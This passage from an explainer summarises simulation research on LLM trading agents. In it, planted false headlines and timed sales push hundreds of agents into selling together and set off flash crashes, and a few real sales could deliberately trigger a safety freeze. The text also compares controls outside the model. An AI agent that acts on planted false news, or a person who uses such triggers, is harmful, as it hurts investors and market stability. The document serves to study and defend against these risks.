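Swift Trade's orders stood for 18 seconds on average, which raises the chance to 7.5%. A spoofer could have a much better chance against an agent that checks the market at the same time every morning. The spoofer would also need a genuine order in place when the agent traded, possibly minutes after the false orders had gone.

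Ordinary layering would not affect an agent that reads only the best quoted prices, but an order that sets a new best price would. Spoofing aimed at these agents might therefore look like Cerisano's small orders outside normal trading hours. Robinhood already offers overnight trading in hundreds of shares and funds, and advertises Loops as a way to run a strategy while the customer sleeps.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

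One agent trading for a small investor can hardly move a share price. Wang and Saxena simulate hundreds of agents reading the same false report. Each agent owns 300 shares of one $100 stock, decides once every 240 seconds, and buys or sells as often as the real models did in the earlier tests. The market also includes value traders, who together buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below $100.

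Selling pushes the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as the others are selling. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, that is 200 shares a second, and the price should fall by about

200 / 80 = $2.50

In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents also own 120,000 shares between them. About 14 in 15 of these agents receive the false headline, and if they all sell, they sell about 467 shares a second and finish within four minutes. By the same calculation, the price would fall by $5.83. The average fall in the simulation with 400 agents was 9.6%, probably because each agent sold all its shares in one order and the simulated market became less able to absorb sales as prices swung.

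Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of 5% or more within the hour. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

These figures depend on the agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The simulated stock is also thinly traded. Crashing a market five times as deep would take about 1,500 agents, or 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, and they would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way. If their owners had left trade approval on, most owners would also have to approve the sale within a few minutes.

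The agents could also turn an ordinary sale into a crash. DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a price fall if their shares were already losing money. With 300 of them in the market, the sale of 120,000 shares that had lowered the price by 2.6% led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, so they did not make the fall worse.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adversarial order flow. The simulated seller has no bad intentions, but someone could make the same sales to set off the agents. Every order would trade, leaving none to cancel. Wang and Saxena do not report whether such a seller could buy the shares back cheaply enough to make a profit.

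### Defences outside the model

Some trading agents divide the work among several language models, which can make them more or less vulnerable to false inputs. In the news study, the attack's success rate fell to 9% when one model made the final decision from several analysts' reports, but was 74% when the models debated each other. The false story still appeared in the analysts' reports in both cases.

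The simulation tested controls that do not rely on the model's judgement. The table gives the average maximum fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last column covers a much larger sale, 220,000 shares in five minutes, which imitates the 2010 flash crash.

| Control | Who could run it | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
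| Ignore news until a second source confirms it | The agent's designer or owner | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Stop any agent that has lost 3% | The broker or owner | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | The broker or owner | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Pause trading when the price hits a band | The exchange | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| No agents in the market | | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

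Checking the headline against a second source removes its effect if that source is independent. But websites often copy each other, and when the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only who published a report would not be enough either, because the hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had come through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

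The loss limit works only if it stops the agent from trading. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. When the researchers gave the agents stop-loss orders with the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

Freezing orders was the best single control across the three shocks, but it also interrupts trading when nothing is wrong, about 0.6 times in a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The freeze starts when the price falls within one minute by three times the normal variation, roughly 20 cents on a $100 share in this market. Someone who wanted to stop the agents from trading could cause such a fall with a few real sales. A deliberate freeze would usually do less damage than making the agents sell, but a broker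 would need to watch for it.

The exchange pause in the simulation copies the rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the false headline never triggered a pause. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The pause did help in the 2010-sized crash, which was faster.

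Few published designs include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source. None of the seven code releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. However, the designs are research prototypes, and none of the releases can send an order to a broker. Companies that offer agents to the public may add their own controls, as Robinhood did with the separate account and trade approval.

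Brokers could run another check that the simulation did not include. A broker can see when hundreds of its customers' agents start selling the same share within minutes, and it could hold those orders briefly while someone looked for the cause. Existing surveillance would not do this, because it is designed to find customers who manipulate the market, and here the customers are the victims. An exchange would find this pattern harder to detect, since each agent's order looks like any other small investor's.

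A broker with built-in agents could also check which data those agents had read before they sold. It would have less evidence about outside agents, which may have read the false report somewhere else.

### What officials have asked for

Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could cause a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers, the danger the simulation illustrates.

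Some rules already require controls outside the model. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. EU standards require algorithmic trading firms to check orders before sending them and to keep a "kill" function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

Both sets of rules deal mainly with one firm or customer trading too much. In the simulation, each agent sells 300 shares it already holds, worth about $30,000. A broker could check each order against the customer's limits, find nothing wrong, and still pass on enough orders to crash the stock.
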